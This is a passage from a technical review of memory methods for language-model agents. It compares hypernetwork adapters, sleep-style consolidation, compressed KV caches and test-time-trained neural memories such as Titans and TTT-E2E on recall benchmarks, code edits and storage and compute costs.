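A loaded adapter can also interfere with the model's other knowledge. Charakorn and colleagues generated an adapter from the sentence "You are a useful assistant" and then asked the model unrelated SQuAD questions. It scored 0.096, compared with 0.201 when the same sentence was in its context window. The likely cause is that every training question was about the document, as with cartridges. Unloading the adapter restores the original model.

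Training the hypernetwork took about five days on eight H200 processors, and each new base model needs its own hypernetwork. An agent would also collect a growing number of adapters. In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this growth unsustainable for a continuous stream of documents. They merge the hypernetwork's intermediate vectors and convert the result into one adapter of fixed size, which worked better than merging finished adapters. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes a newer hypernetwork that generates the adapter's weights for all layers jointly, whereas Doc-to-LoRA generates them for each layer independently.

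Hypernetworks also let developers combine text with learning in weights. *vSFT* notes that a developer can store and edit the text and generate the adapter only when the agent needs it. If the user comes to like the date library, the developer can change the sentence and generate a new adapter. *vSFT* uses this approach to update an agent's weights repeatedly in response to a supervisor's comments.

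### Google's sleep framework

Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published in October 2026, presents a method that alternates between taking in new material and reorganizing it. It builds on the continuum memory system from *Nested Learning*, with its fast and slow blocks of weights. Before each update of a fast block, the model copies what the block has learned into a slower one. Behrouz and colleagues call this consolidation:

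1. The software computes the fast block's next update but doesn't apply it yet.
2. It adds a small set of new weights to the next slower block.
3. It trains only the new weights, so that the model with the update behaves like the model before it.
4. It applies the update, activates the new weights and clears any that earlier sleep periods had added to the fast block.

Step 3 is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The older version acts as the teacher and generates the training text, since the model receives little or no outside data during sleep. The updated version learns to match the teacher's probabilities. It also tries to continue passages that the teacher wrote, and earns a reward of

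$$r=\gamma\, r_{\text{meaning}}+(1-\gamma)\left(1-\frac{z}{\ell}\right)$$

where $r_{\text{meaning}}$ is 1 if the continuation means the same as the teacher's and 0 otherwise. The number of edits needed to turn one into the other is $z$, $\ell$ is the length of the longer one, and $\gamma$ sets the balance. A continuation of 100 tokens that needs 20 edits scores 0.8 on the second part, which drops to 0 if $z$ passes a threshold.

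The next step is "dreaming", which here means training on generated examples, whereas Anthropic's process of the same name rewrites notes. The model writes examples based on recent material and randomly mixes in some unrelated knowledge. The software selects the examples likely to change the model most, plus a few random ones, and fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each. As in SEAL, it rewards examples that improve a copy's performance.

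On SQuAD, using the same model as SEAL, the full method raised accuracy for single passages from 31.9 to 48.9 percent, while SEAL reached 46.7 percent. With 200 passages, the method scored 46.2 percent and SEAL scored 43.2 percent. Without dreaming, single-passage accuracy was 35.7 percent, so more than three-quarters of the gain depended on the generated examples.

Consolidation made more difference when the model learned things in sequence. In one test, a model learned to translate Kalamang and Manchu, one after the other. An ordinary model that relied on its context window lost most of what it had gained. With three stages of consolidation, the model did almost as well as when it learned each language alone. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters also learned new categories of text in stages, and consolidation beat elastic weight consolidation on all three datasets. These tests measure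 whether a model forgets earlier lessons as it learns new ones, but not how much of its original ability it loses.

*Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate method with a similar name, in which the model periodically converts recent context into fast weights and then clears its KV cache.

### Evidence that models learn skills

Most of the results above concern facts, which an agent could also look up in a file, but two of the methods have results on skills. ARC is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples, and AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions.

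| Method | Model | Test | Unmodified model | Best rival method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Llama 3.2 1B | 8 ARC puzzles | 0% | 20% | 72.5% |
| Sleep | Llama 3.2 1B | 8 ARC puzzles | 0% | 72.5% (SEAL) | 80% |
| Sleep | Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2024 | 49.8% | 51.6% | 53.2% |
| Sleep | Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 73.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% |
| Sleep | Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 68.1% | 68.1% | 69.0% |
| Sleep | Qwen3-8B | HMMT 2025 | 42.4% | 45.1% | 46.1% |

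For ARC, SEAL's self-edit specifies how to vary the examples, such as by rotating or flipping them, and what learning rate and training length to use, rather than listing implications. The 72.5 percent score means that 29 of 40 self-edits succeeded. Zweiger and colleagues selected puzzles that the model could solve with the right training settings, and a hand-designed setup solved all of them. Each update was for only one puzzle, so the test doesn't show skill building up over time.

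The mathematics gains are small, and they come from comparing ways of training a model to reason, not ways of learning from an agent's own sessions. Training for one skill can also harm others. Behrouz and colleagues cite a study of self-distillation in which a model learned mathematics from a copy of itself that had extra information. The model's performance on unfamiliar kinds of problems fell by up to 40 percent, apparently because it stopped expressing uncertainty as it reasoned.

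The measured results for all four methods come from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Supporters of learning in weights most want an agent to get better at its job over time, but none of the experiments followed one through weeks of work to see whether it did.

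## Whether compressed memory keeps exact details and supports multi-step reasoning

Compressed tokens preserve some kinds of information much better than others. The fullest controlled evidence is still the 2024 study by Deng and colleagues, which *What to Keep, What to Forget* calls the most rigorous study of gist compression. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2-7B further training on 3 billion tokens of general text, at compression ratios of 4, 8, 16 and 32. They then tested the models on text prediction, reasoning and seven kinds of long-context task. These are some of Llama's scores with the best design, keys and values placed among the words:

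| Task | No compression | Ratio 4 | Ratio 8 | Ratio 16 | Ratio 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering from retrieved documents | 61.8 | 60.6 | 57.6 | 55.4 | 53.1 |
| Questions about long documents | 41.6 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 40.4 | 37.6 |
| Learning a task from many examples | 62.3 | 70.6 | 68.1 | 49.3 | 36.4 |
| Ranking documents by relevance | 39.9 | 23.4 | 14.5 | 10.0 | 3.1 |
| Synthetic recall (finding planted details) | 93.9 | 40.6 | 26.9 | 13.8 | 11.9 |

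At a compression ratio of 4, the model lost about one point on questions about retrieved documents but more than half its score on synthetic recall. A rough version of a document is often enough to answer a question about its main subject, because the answer usually fits the rest of the text. Synthetic recall tests whether the model can retrieve a planted number that appears only once and can't be worked out from the surrounding text.

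### How details get lost

Deng and colleagues tested what the compressed tokens contained by training separate decoders to turn each one back into the text it had replaced. The stronger decoder, a full 8-billion-parameter Llama model, recovered 77.3 percent of the tokens in a collection of books at a compression ratio of 4, 39.9 percent at a ratio of 8, and 10.0 percent at a ratio of 32.

Suppose that Monday's commit hash breaks into 25 tokens and that each has an independent 77.3 percent chance of surviving. The chance that the whole hash survives is

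$$0.773^{25} \approx 0.0016$$

or about one in 600. This is only a rough guide, because a compressor doesn't preserve all tokens equally well. In another test at the same ratio, the model recalled a planted eight-digit number 84.5 percent of the time.

That second test also showed that compression tends to lose surprising details. The researchers added one sentence to a document, giving the "special food" or "special number" of either the document's subject or an unrelated "Mr. Tree". At a compression ratio of 4, recall was almost the same for both names. At a ratio of 8, recall of the food was 50.7 percent for the document's subject and 35.8 percent for Mr. Tree, and recall of the number was 69.2 percent and 59.0 percent, respectively. A commit hash mentioned once in a long discussion of login data would be a similarly surprising detail.

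Compression also makes long strings harder to reproduce exactly. Deng and colleagues asked models to repeat 32-digit identifiers, which are eight digits shorter than a commit hash. With full attention, a model that got the first four digits right almost always got the rest right too. With compression, less than half as many answers were correct for all 32 digits as for the first four. This is probably because compression spreads a long string over several compressed tokens, so the model can find the beginning but then fail to reproduce the rest.

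Performance also drops at the boundaries between segments. The model compresses every 2,048 tokens and then starts a new segment, where at first it has almost only compressed tokens to work from. Its predictions are worst at that point and improve as ordinary text accumulates. When the researchers shortened the context so that the answer began exactly at a boundary, the model scored 31.9 on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with over 50 at every compression ratio in the main tests. An agent that compressed its history in large blocks could see a similar drop just after each compression.

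### Whether reasoning survives

On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Llama scored 64.8 without compression and 59.2 at a ratio of 4. On GSM8K it scored 51.2 without compression and 52.2 with it. Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to the length of the solutions, which take a few dozen tokens in GSM8K and often several hundred in BIG-Bench Hard. A longer solution is more likely to extend into a new segment, where the model must continue from a compressed version of its own earlier steps. Any error it makes there affects all the steps that follow.

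Neither benchmark tests much reasoning from stored facts, because the compressed text in both consisted mainly of worked examples, which the model could largely do without. Ranking documents is closer to what an agent needs, because the model has to compare many compressed passages with one another. An agent would have to make similar comparisons to choose among five designs its team had discussed on different days. Llama's score on the ranking task fell from 39.9 to 23.4 at a compression ratio of 4.

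Newer work suggests that better training can prevent much of the loss in long solutions. In *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale*, Li, McLeish and colleagues (2026) trained a small encoder to compress text for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They trained on nearly 400 billion tokens for each compression ratio, more than a hundred times as many as Deng and colleagues used.

They then had the model compress its own reasoning as it solved the 5,000 problems in the MATH test set. After every 512 new tokens of reasoning, the encoder replaced the oldest 512 still in text with 32 vectors, a ratio of 16. At least the latest 256 tokens always stayed as text. The model solved 90.52 percent of the problems this way and 92.46 percent without compression. Compression therefore led to about a quarter more wrong answers, but the loss was smaller than Deng and colleagues found on BIG-Bench Hard at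 a ratio of 4.

The training data included solutions with compressed passages, which helped the model on this test. Keeping the problem itself in text also helped, because the model never had to recover the original numbers from vectors. The main comparison does not include a version that deleted the older reasoning instead of compressing it, so it is unclear how much the vectors contributed.

### What a vector can hold and what an encoder stores

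The compressed tokens in these experiments had more than enough capacity to store the details they lost. In Llama 3.1 8B, the keys and values of one compressed token take up 131,072 bytes, or about a million bits. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so each ordinary token carries at most 17 bits of information. At a compression ratio of 4, each compressed token replaces four ordinary tokens and so needs to store at most 68 bits.

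Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much text a model can reproduce from a single input vector, which is far smaller than a full set of keys and values. For each text, they trained a one-vector soft prompt directly, without an encoder, until the frozen model predicted that text.

The vector's size sets an upper limit on the number of tokens $L$ that it can store:

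$$L \le \frac{d \times b}{\log_2 |V|}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in the vector, $b$ the number of bits in each entry and $|V|$ the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. For Llama 3.1 8B, with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each, the limit is about 3,860 tokens. In practice, the model could reproduce passages of up to 1,568 tokens from one vector. It did equally well on fan fiction published after its release, so it wasn't simply reciting books from its training data.

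One vector could store at most 792 tokens of random words. Kuratov and colleagues found that the limit depends on how unpredictable a text is, not on its length. One vector removed about 4,900 bits of uncertainty from a passage of a book and about 4,500 from random words. A commit hash contains 160 bits, so it would use a few percent of that capacity. Capacity also grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model, could store 512 tokens in one vector and 7,168 in sixteen.

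Even these vectors are not exact. A passage counted as stored if the model correctly predicted over 99 percent of its tokens when given the correct preceding tokens at each step. At 99 percent accuracy, if errors fell at random, a 25-token hash would be fully correct only about 78 percent of the time. More training on a short text might well remove the remaining errors.

Trained encoders have far less capacity, and Kuratov and colleagues say they can usually compress text losslessly only up to a ratio of about 10. An encoder has to produce its vectors in one pass, while gradient descent can take many steps to fit a vector to one text. As with cartridges, this takes too much computation for an agent to do for everything it reads. It is also unknown whether a model can use such a vector for anything except reciting the text, a limitation the first cartridges had.

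What an encoder stores depends heavily on its training objective. In early experiments, Li and colleagues trained encoders only to reproduce their input. The models reconstructed text almost perfectly but could not use it for any other task. When the researchers trained encoders only to predict the text that came next, the models could use the compressed passage for other tasks but tended to lose exact strings. The final version combined both objectives.

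Deng and colleagues also improved recall by changing the training. They rewarded each compressed token for reconstructing the words it replaced, and gave extra weight to predictions that depended on earlier segments. At a compression ratio of 4, this raised the synthetic recall score from 40.6 to 62.1, still far below the 93.9 without compression. At a ratio of 16, the score rose only from 13.8 to 14.9. They tested models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on contexts of up to 16,000 tokens, and suggest that larger models, which have more layers, might lose less.

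### Code edits

Many coding agents edit code by quoting the exact passage they want to replace, as Claude does with its memory files, so one wrong character normally makes the edit fail. Zou, Wang and Hao (2026), in *Compress What You See, Not What You Say*, tested how well compression preserves such quotations by collecting 358 strings that agents had copied from earlier tool output into later actions and asking Li and colleagues' models to recite them from compressed text. The models got 20.4 percent exactly right at a compression ratio of 4, 15.6 percent at 8 and 15.1 percent at 16.

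Exact recall remained poor even after far more training than Deng and colleagues used. Using four times as many vectors raised the score by only about five points, which is further evidence that memory capacity is not the main constraint.

Benchmarks that accept near matches can hide small copying errors. Gelvan and colleagues tested their compressor on RepoQA, where a model has to find and reproduce a function from a description of what it does, before the compressor failed on real software problems. The model succeeded 69 percent of the time with compression, compared with 65 percent for the unmodified model with the full code. But RepoQA counts a copy as correct if it is similar enough to the original. Gelvan and colleagues found cases where the model inserted an extra folder name into a web address or file path. Such a copy might pass a similarity test, but an agent that tried to open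 the file would get an error.

Compressing code into shorter text can cause the same failure. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 one attempt at each of 40 programming tasks. When Claude had the original code in its context, 27 of its edits matched the file and took effect, but only 15 did when it had a compressed version that cut token use by 73 percent. The compression had altered or removed the lines that Claude needed to quote.

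### Keeping exact strings as text

Supporters of compression reply that an agent doesn't have to compress everything. Zou and colleagues built an agent that keeps its instructions, its own messages and the latest few tool outputs as text, and compresses older outputs at a ratio of 16. They tested it with two 4-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and SWE-Master, a version of Qwen3 trained for software work. The table gives the number of problems solved, out of 499 from SWE-bench Verified, as the agent kept more outputs in text:

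| Recent outputs kept as text | Qwen3 | SWE-Master |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 51 |
| 1 | 47 | 88 |
| 2 | 65 | 103 |
| 3 | 68 | 111 |
| 4 | 76 | 108 |
| 8 | 72 | 115 |
| All | 80 | 128 |

Each result comes from a single run. When the researchers repeated the Qwen3 test twice with everything in text, the agent solved 64 and 68 problems instead of 80. The small differences in the lower half of the table may therefore be chance, but the drop when the agent kept one output or none is too large to dismiss.

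In a closer look at 20 problems, the agents with fully compressed outputs kept working but got little done. They tried to edit files by quoting lines they had reconstructed incorrectly. Edits failed even though the editing tool accepted a near match when only one passage in the file was close enough. When the agents reopened a file to check it, the system compressed that output too.

The compressed history itself was useful in some settings. Over repeated runs, SWE-Master solved 21.8 percent of the problems when the system kept the three most recent outputs in text and compressed the older ones, and 17.6 percent when it deleted the older ones instead. The original model with full text solved 27.5 percent. For Qwen3, deleting old outputs worked as well as compressing them. But when Zou and colleagues limited Qwen3's context to 32,000 tokens, the agent solved 42 of 199 problems with compression,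 26 with deletion and 22 with everything in text.

A model can recall exact text better and still be a worse agent, because training it to read compressed tokens can change how it acts. One version of Qwen3 recited 35 of 96 test strings correctly but solved only 4 of 20 problems, while another recited 26 strings and solved 10 problems. The first version had learned to imitate a larger model, and it often got stuck repeating itself.

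An agent can also compress a passage and fetch the original when it needs the exact words. Li and colleagues split long texts into chunks of 1,024 tokens, compressed them at a ratio of 16, and gave the model a tool that returned the original text of any chunk. The tool substantially improved the model's recall of planted details. However, the texts had at most 16,000 tokens, and the model could use the tool enough times to reopen every chunk. The test therefore shows that access to the exact text helps, but it is weaker evidence that a model can tell from compressed tokens which chunk to open.

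Fetching originals also reduces the savings from compression. *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026) examines a system that restores the original text for one turn and then removes it. Each restoration wastes the compressed copy that the original replaces.

On 29 of their tasks, Weinberger and Hozez added a small amount of unaltered text from the relevant files to the compressed code, and the share of edits that took effect rose from 31 to 83 percent. The benchmark had already identified the relevant files, which a real agent would first have to find. The edits that took effect also weren't necessarily correct. Claude solved 2 of the 29 tasks with excerpts and compressed code, and 5 with excerpts and the original code, although these numbers are too small to establish a difference.

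Removing most of the code can help if the agent keeps the right parts unchanged. Jia, Barr and Mechtaev (2026), in *Compressing Code Context for LLM-based Issue Resolution*, trained a small model to select the blocks of code needed for a fix. It keeps each block word for word and marks where it has left lines out. This shortened the code by a factor of about six and raised the rate of solved problems by 5.0 to 9.2 percent across three leading models, probably because their input contained less irrelevant code. The method uses ordinary text throughout, so the result is stronger evidence for selecting what to keep than for learned vectors.

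For Monday's session, an agent could compress the long discussion of login data and keep the commit hash in a text file, where it would take about 25 tokens. Zou and colleagues' rule of keeping the latest outputs wouldn't preserve the hash, because by Thursday it would be among the oldest. A program could look for strings that resemble hashes, file paths or version numbers and save them automatically, but it would miss details that look ordinary, such as a limit of seven retries. To recover those, the agent would need the original log, and its compressed memory would have to keep enough of the discussion for the agent to find the right place in that log.

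## Whether test-time-trained memory recalls facts from long contexts

A model with a neural memory such as Titans can recall a fact that has left its attention window only if the memory's weights retained it. An agent that compresses its history, by contrast, can keep the original text and reread it. Researchers test this kind of recall in neural memories by hiding facts in a long input and asking the model for them at the end.

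### What the tests measure

The simplest test, called needle in a haystack, plants one fact in a long distracting text. Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*, argued that finding it shows only a superficial understanding of the text, and built a harder set of tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | A similar case for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Single needle | Return the one planted value | Recalling the only commit hash in a session |
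| Multi-key | Return one value and ignore others with different labels | Picking the current release's hash from several |
| Multi-value | Return every value planted under one label | Listing every library the user has rejected |
| Multi-query | Return the values for several labels | Recalling the hashes of several releases |
| Variable tracking | Follow a chain such as X2 = X1, X3 = X2 | Tracing a setting copied between files |
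| Word counting | Find the most common words in a long list | Finding the most frequent error in a log |

Single-needle tests have three common versions. The pass-key version hides a number among repeated sentences such as "The grass is green." The second hides a seven-digit number in essays, and the third hides a 32-digit identifier (a UUID), the most similar of the three to a commit hash. The pass-key version is probably the easiest for a neural memory, because repeated sentences soon stop causing surprise, which leaves little to store except the number.

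*BABILong* (Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can combine facts from short statements scattered through the text of books. For example, if Mary picked up the milk and later walked to the hallway, the model has to work out that the milk is in the hallway. The order matters, because Mary may move again. This is closer to an agent's work, in which later events often change what an earlier note means.

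Neither RULER nor BABILong tests memory between sessions. *ATANT v1.1* (2026), a paper on evaluating agent memory, notes that no RULER task involves a second interaction, an update or a persistent store. BABILong lacks these too, since each of its tasks is a single long prompt. A model could therefore get a perfect score on both and remember nothing in the next session. A low score is more informative, because a memory that loses a fact within one input cannot carry it into the next session.

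### Needle scores for Titans, ATLAS and Hope

Behrouz and colleagues trained Titans models with between 170 and 760 million parameters on texts of 4,000 tokens, then tested them on longer ones. At 16,000 tokens, the neural memory without attention found 96.2 percent of the pass-keys and 80.2 percent of the numbers hidden in essays. When the memory provided context for attention, Titans found 98.4 percent of the pass-keys and 97.4 percent of the numbers. TTT, an earlier test-time-trained design, found 88.4 percent of the pass-keys but only 4.4 percent of the numbers. The researchers mention fine-tuning only for the BABILong benchmark, so the models apparently had no special training for these tasks.

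That comparison left out the most important rival for exact recall, a transformer with full attention. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz and colleagues included one. They trained all the models from scratch on about 50 billion tokens and tested Titans and Hope without attention. These are the percentages of correct answers at 16,000 tokens:

| Task | Transformer | Titans | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-key | 79.8 | 100 | 100 |
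| Number in essays | 94.2 | 75.4 | 78.2 |
| UUID | 40.8 | 21.2 | 24.8 |
| Multi-key | 61.4 | 8.2 | 14.8 |
| Multi-query | 29.8 | 9.4 | 14.2 |
| Multi-value | 21.5 | 8.2 | 11.4 |

The neural memories beat the transformer only on the pass-key tests. Hope scored higher than Titans on all the other tests, but on the multi-key task it still found less than a quarter as many needles as the transformer. Replacing Hope's self-modifying memory with full attention brought its scores close to the transformer's, including 60.8 percent on the multi-key task.

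ATLAS improved on Titans by a similarly small amount, finding 84.0 percent of the numbers at 16,000 tokens compared with 80.2 percent. Behrouz and colleagues also tested ATLAS on six sets of questions that require finding an answer in a text. The transformer averaged 53.6, ATLAS 43.7 and Titans 42.3. Most of the transformer's lead came from tasks that involve extracting specific details. On FDA, which uses regulatory documents, the transformer scored 72.5 and ATLAS 40.7. On SQuAD, they scored 48.1 and 44.1.

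### BABILong and the effect of fine-tuning

The most striking claim for Titans is that a small Titans model, after fine-tuning on BABILong, beat GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on that task. It reportedly also beat Llama 3.1 8B with a search system, although Llama had about 70 times as many parameters.

This result is stronger evidence for the value of fine-tuning than for the value of memory, because the large models had no training on the task. Kuratov and colleagues had already found that a Recurrent Memory Transformer with 137 million parameters and a memory of 16 vectors beat GPT-4 in the same way. They trained it separately on each kind of question, with 10,000 examples and texts of up to 16,000 tokens, and it still worked on texts of over 10 million tokens.

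Sixteen vectors can't hold a 10-million-token text, but the model needed to keep only the few statements about people and objects. Kuratov and colleagues acknowledge that these statements use a small set of names and objects, so a fine-tuned model can quickly learn which words distinguish them from the surrounding book text. Fine-tuning also helped GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, which use ordinary attention. After training on 1,000 examples of the simplest question type, each model had roughly the same accuracy at every context length it could handle. An agent can't prepare this way because it doesn't know in advance what kind of fact its later work will need.

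Titans also beat the fine-tuned Recurrent Memory Transformer. This comparison is fairer because both models were trained on the task, and it suggests that a larger memory helps. Behrouz and colleagues took the Recurrent Memory Transformer's scores from the benchmark paper.

ATLAS and Hope performed about as well as Titans up to 1 million tokens. At 10 million, Titans' accuracy dropped, while ATLAS stayed above 80 percent and Hope also remained accurate. These scores also came after fine-tuning, and *Nested Learning* warns that all the small models, including Hope, can do much worse without it. That is hard to reconcile with the original Titans paper, which reports that Titans also beat GPT-4 in a test with only a few examples in the prompt.

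Fine-tuning can also greatly improve recall in another memory design, Infini-attention. *Needle in the Haystack for Memory Based Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Infini-attention found every pass-key in texts of up to 1 million tokens after fine-tuning on that task, but roughly 10 percent at 128,000 tokens without fine-tuning.

### Tests by other teams

Google published no code with the Titans paper, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, rebuilt the model from its description. The description omitted the number of attention heads and layers. It also left unclear whether predictions should come from every chunk of text or only the last, how to shorten the output after adding memory vectors, and whether memory-as-context blocks could be stacked. The researchers tried several plausible versions.

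Their hardware limited them to sequences of 128 to 512 tokens, split into chunks of typically 32 to 128 tokens, and they ran no needle tests. In a film recommendation task, adding the memory to an attention-only version raised the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the right film always comes first, from 0.342 to 0.437. BERT4Rec, an established recommender that reads the whole sequence at once, scored 0.445. In predicting missing words in news articles, the memory raised accuracy from 5.2 to 5.5 percent. An ordinary transformer reached 5.6 percent, though Titans had a slightly higher F1 score.

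Di Nepi and colleagues conclude that the memory makes up for what the model loses by splitting its input into chunks, but not always fully. The memory alone slightly beat two established models at forecasting temperatures, but its error was 0.487, higher than the 0.420 reported in the Titans paper for the same dataset. Di Nepi's team attributes this gap to their simplified version and to the model's sensitivity to its settings.

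They also froze the rest of the model and trained only the memory on new articles. After 50 passes through the data, the scores had changed only in the fourth decimal place, possibly because the frozen layers never learned to use what the memory had stored.

Zahn and Chana saw a similar problem when they gave a very small Titans model between 10 and 50 facts. Its training loss showed that it had stored all of them, but it could complete only 0 to 40 percent when asked. When given answer choices, it got 45 to 85 percent right. They were promoting a rival method, and their model's vectors had only 128 numbers, so this is weak evidence about larger models. In *On Memory* (2025), which compares memories for models that predict images, the Titans versions did worse than the baseline on most measures of image quality.

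None of these teams reran the RULER or BABILong tests, so the high scores for Titans, ATLAS and Hope come only from experiments by Behrouz and colleagues.

### Recall in TTT-E2E

The clearest negative result comes from the inventors of another design. Tandon and colleagues compared TTT-E2E with full attention using models of 3 billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned on books at a length of 128,000 tokens. These are the percentages of pass-keys found:

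| Length of text | Full attention | TTT-E2E | Sliding window alone | Share of text inside an 8,000-token window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 16,000 | 100 | 46 | 50 | 50 |
| 32,000 | 100 | 24 | 26 | 25 |
| 64,000 | 100 | 13 | 13 | 12.5 |
| 128,000 | 99 | 6 | 7 | 6.3 |

TTT-E2E's scores closely follow the last column. The model evidently found the needle when attention could still reach it and almost never otherwise, so the updated weights added nothing measurable. For UUIDs at 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E scored 3 percent and full attention scored 64 percent. A version trained with a key-value loss, as Titans is, did no better.

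Yet TTT-E2E predicted ordinary text better than full attention did at every position up to 128,000 tokens. Tandon and colleagues explain that their method compresses the text and leaves out details that seem irrelevant, such as a needle. Lower perplexity therefore doesn't show that a model can recall a particular fact, though many of these papers report it as evidence of better memory.

### Why a fixed-size memory loses facts

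A memory with $B$ bits has at most $2^B$ states, while a list of $n$ commit hashes has $2^{160n}$ possible values. If $160n > B$, some two different lists must leave the memory in the same state. The model then can't distinguish them, just as it can't distinguish two histories with the same summary.

The way the memory learns is a more likely cause of the TTT-E2E scores than this limit, which can't explain them. The 760-million-parameter version updates 88 million parameters, or about 1.4 billion bits at 16 bits each. A text of 128,000 tokens contains at most about 2.2 million bits, and the larger model failed well before that length. Each update uses the average gradient over about 1,000 tokens, and a 25-token hash makes up only 2.5 percent of them. Earlier training also rewarded the model for predicting typical text, which rarely depends on recalling an arbitrary string.

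Full attention avoids this problem because its cache has an entry for every token. *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) reports that, even at lengths the models had trained on, the fixed-state models Mamba-2 and DeltaNet did poorly on an easy version of the test, while Transformers found nearly all the needles.

### Adding full attention

In Tandon and colleagues' tests, a hybrid of sliding-window and full-attention layers found 69 percent of the pass-keys at 64,000 tokens even without a neural memory, compared with 13 percent for sliding windows alone. At 128,000 tokens the hybrid found only 21 percent, so a few full-attention layers don't guarantee good recall.

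*Titan-Llama* (Pan and Behrouz, 2026) added neural memories to the first four of the 16 layers in Llama 3.2 1B. Those four layers could then attend only to the current 512-token segment, while the other 12 kept full attention. Pan and Behrouz froze the original weights and trained the added parts to help predict the next token. This training apparently supplied what the frozen model in *Titans Revisited* had lacked. At 16,000 tokens, the length of the longest training texts, the modified model found 88.0 percent of single needles, compared with 100 percent for the original Llama. At 32,000 tokens, the scores were 78.7 and 99.3 percent. On the multi-query task at that length, they were 34.5 and 83.5 percent.

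One table in the paper makes the memory look better than this, with Titan-Llama scoring 86 percent on UUIDs at 16,000 tokens and full attention scoring 64 percent. But the 64 percent matches the score Tandon and colleagues published for their own 3-billion-parameter model. The original Llama averaged 100 percent on single needles at that length, so it found every UUID.

Pan and Behrouz then restricted the other 12 layers to the current segment too, which left the neural memory as the only link to earlier text. The model could no longer reliably retrieve needles from earlier segments. On the multi-query task at 4,000 tokens, it scored 3.5 percent, compared with 2.0 percent without any memory. The full-attention layers had therefore been doing most of the exact recall. The memory still helped with questions about long documents, raising accuracy on LongHealth from 15.8 to 32.3 percent, though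 the original Llama scored 54.3 percent. Behrouz led the work on Titans, so the result is unlikely to reflect bias against the design.

*In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) has the best evidence that updating weights can improve a model that already has full attention. The method changes some of the model's existing feed-forward weights as it reads. The paper argues that a loss like the one in Titans teaches the memory to reproduce the current token, whereas copying a string requires the token that came next, so the method trains on upcoming tokens instead. After two copies of Qwen3-4B received the same further training, the average RULER score at 128,000 tokens was 77.0 for the copy with the method and 74.8 for the one without it. Tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B, at up to 64,000 tokens, also showed gains of no more than about three points.

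The method helped more when attention was limited. In a 4-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with sliding-window attention, it raised the average RULER score at 8,000 tokens from 9.9 to 26.8. A model with full attention and without the method scored 38.1. These averages include tasks such as word counting, so they don't show how much of the gain came from exact recall.

The largest model in these tests of test-time training is the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, and none of the papers reports using such a memory in a commercial assistant. The large released model with the most similar design is Kimi Linear, which also combines layers that keep a fixed-size state with some full-attention layers.

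## How much compute, storage and money non-text memory saves

Compressed and neural memories lose exact details that plain text keeps, so much of the case for them rests on cost. Suppose an agent runs on Llama 3.1 8B and has a history of 100,000 tokens from earlier sessions. Kfir and Kfir put this model's cache at 131,072 bytes per token and plain text at about 4.5, which gives these sizes:

| What the agent stores | Size | Time before the model can start on a question |
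|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.45 MB | 10.5 s (prefill) |
| Full KV cache | 13.1 GB | 2.6 s (loading) |
| KV cache compressed 16 times | 0.82 GB | 0.16 s (loading) |
| Soft prompt of 32 vectors | 262 KB | Almost none |
| Neural memory | Fixed, e.g. 176 MB | 0.04 s (loading) |

The times were calculated, not measured, for a disk that delivers 5 gigabytes per second and a graphics processor that sustains 400 trillion operations per second. The 176-megabyte figure comes from the 760-million-parameter TTT-E2E model. A neural memory for an 8-billion-parameter model would probably be larger, but its size would stay the same whether the agent had read 100,000 tokens or 10 million.

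The soft prompt is too small to hold the history. Each of its 32 vectors would have to encode more than 3,000 tokens, while Kuratov and colleagues fit at most 1,568 tokens into a vector, even when they trained it on that text alone. The soft prompt could still store a user's habits.

### Writing, storing, loading and answering

Writing text memory takes almost no compute, because the agent's log already exists. A full KV cache requires one prefill, and a compressed cache requires a prefill plus running the compressor. Training a cartridge on eight processors for 30 minutes takes four processor-hours, about 1,400 times as much compute as one prefill of this history.

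If disk space costs 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing full caches costs about 26 cents a month for one such user and about $262,000 a month for a million. For a million users, caches compressed 16 times cost about $16,000 a month, and text costs $9.

Compression saves the most while the model is answering. At that point, text takes up as much memory as a full cache, because prefill turns it into the same 13.1 gigabytes of keys and values. Kfir and Kfir estimate that one H200 graphics processor, which has 141 gigabytes of memory, has room for 8 users with full 100,000-token caches or 135 with compressed ones. They first set aside 10 percent of the memory, plus 16.1 gigabytes for the model's weights.

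Compression also speeds up decoding, and the possible gain grows with the number of users sharing the processor. At each decoding step, the processor reads the model's weights once for all users but reads each user's cache separately. With one user, compression cuts the data read per step from 29.2 to 16.9 gigabytes, so decoding can be at most 1.7 times faster. With eight users, it cuts the data from about 121 to 23 gigabytes, which raises the limit to about 5.3 times.

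### When reading the text again is faster than loading a cache

A saved cache helps only if the disk can deliver it faster than the processor can recompute it. For a history of $N$ tokens, prefill takes roughly $2PN + 2LdN^2$ operations, where $P$ is the number of parameters, $L$ the number of layers and $d$ the length of a hidden state. The first term covers the weights and the second covers attention. If each token's cache takes up $b$ bytes, the disk delivers $\beta$ bytes per second and the processor performs $R$ operations per second, loading is slower when

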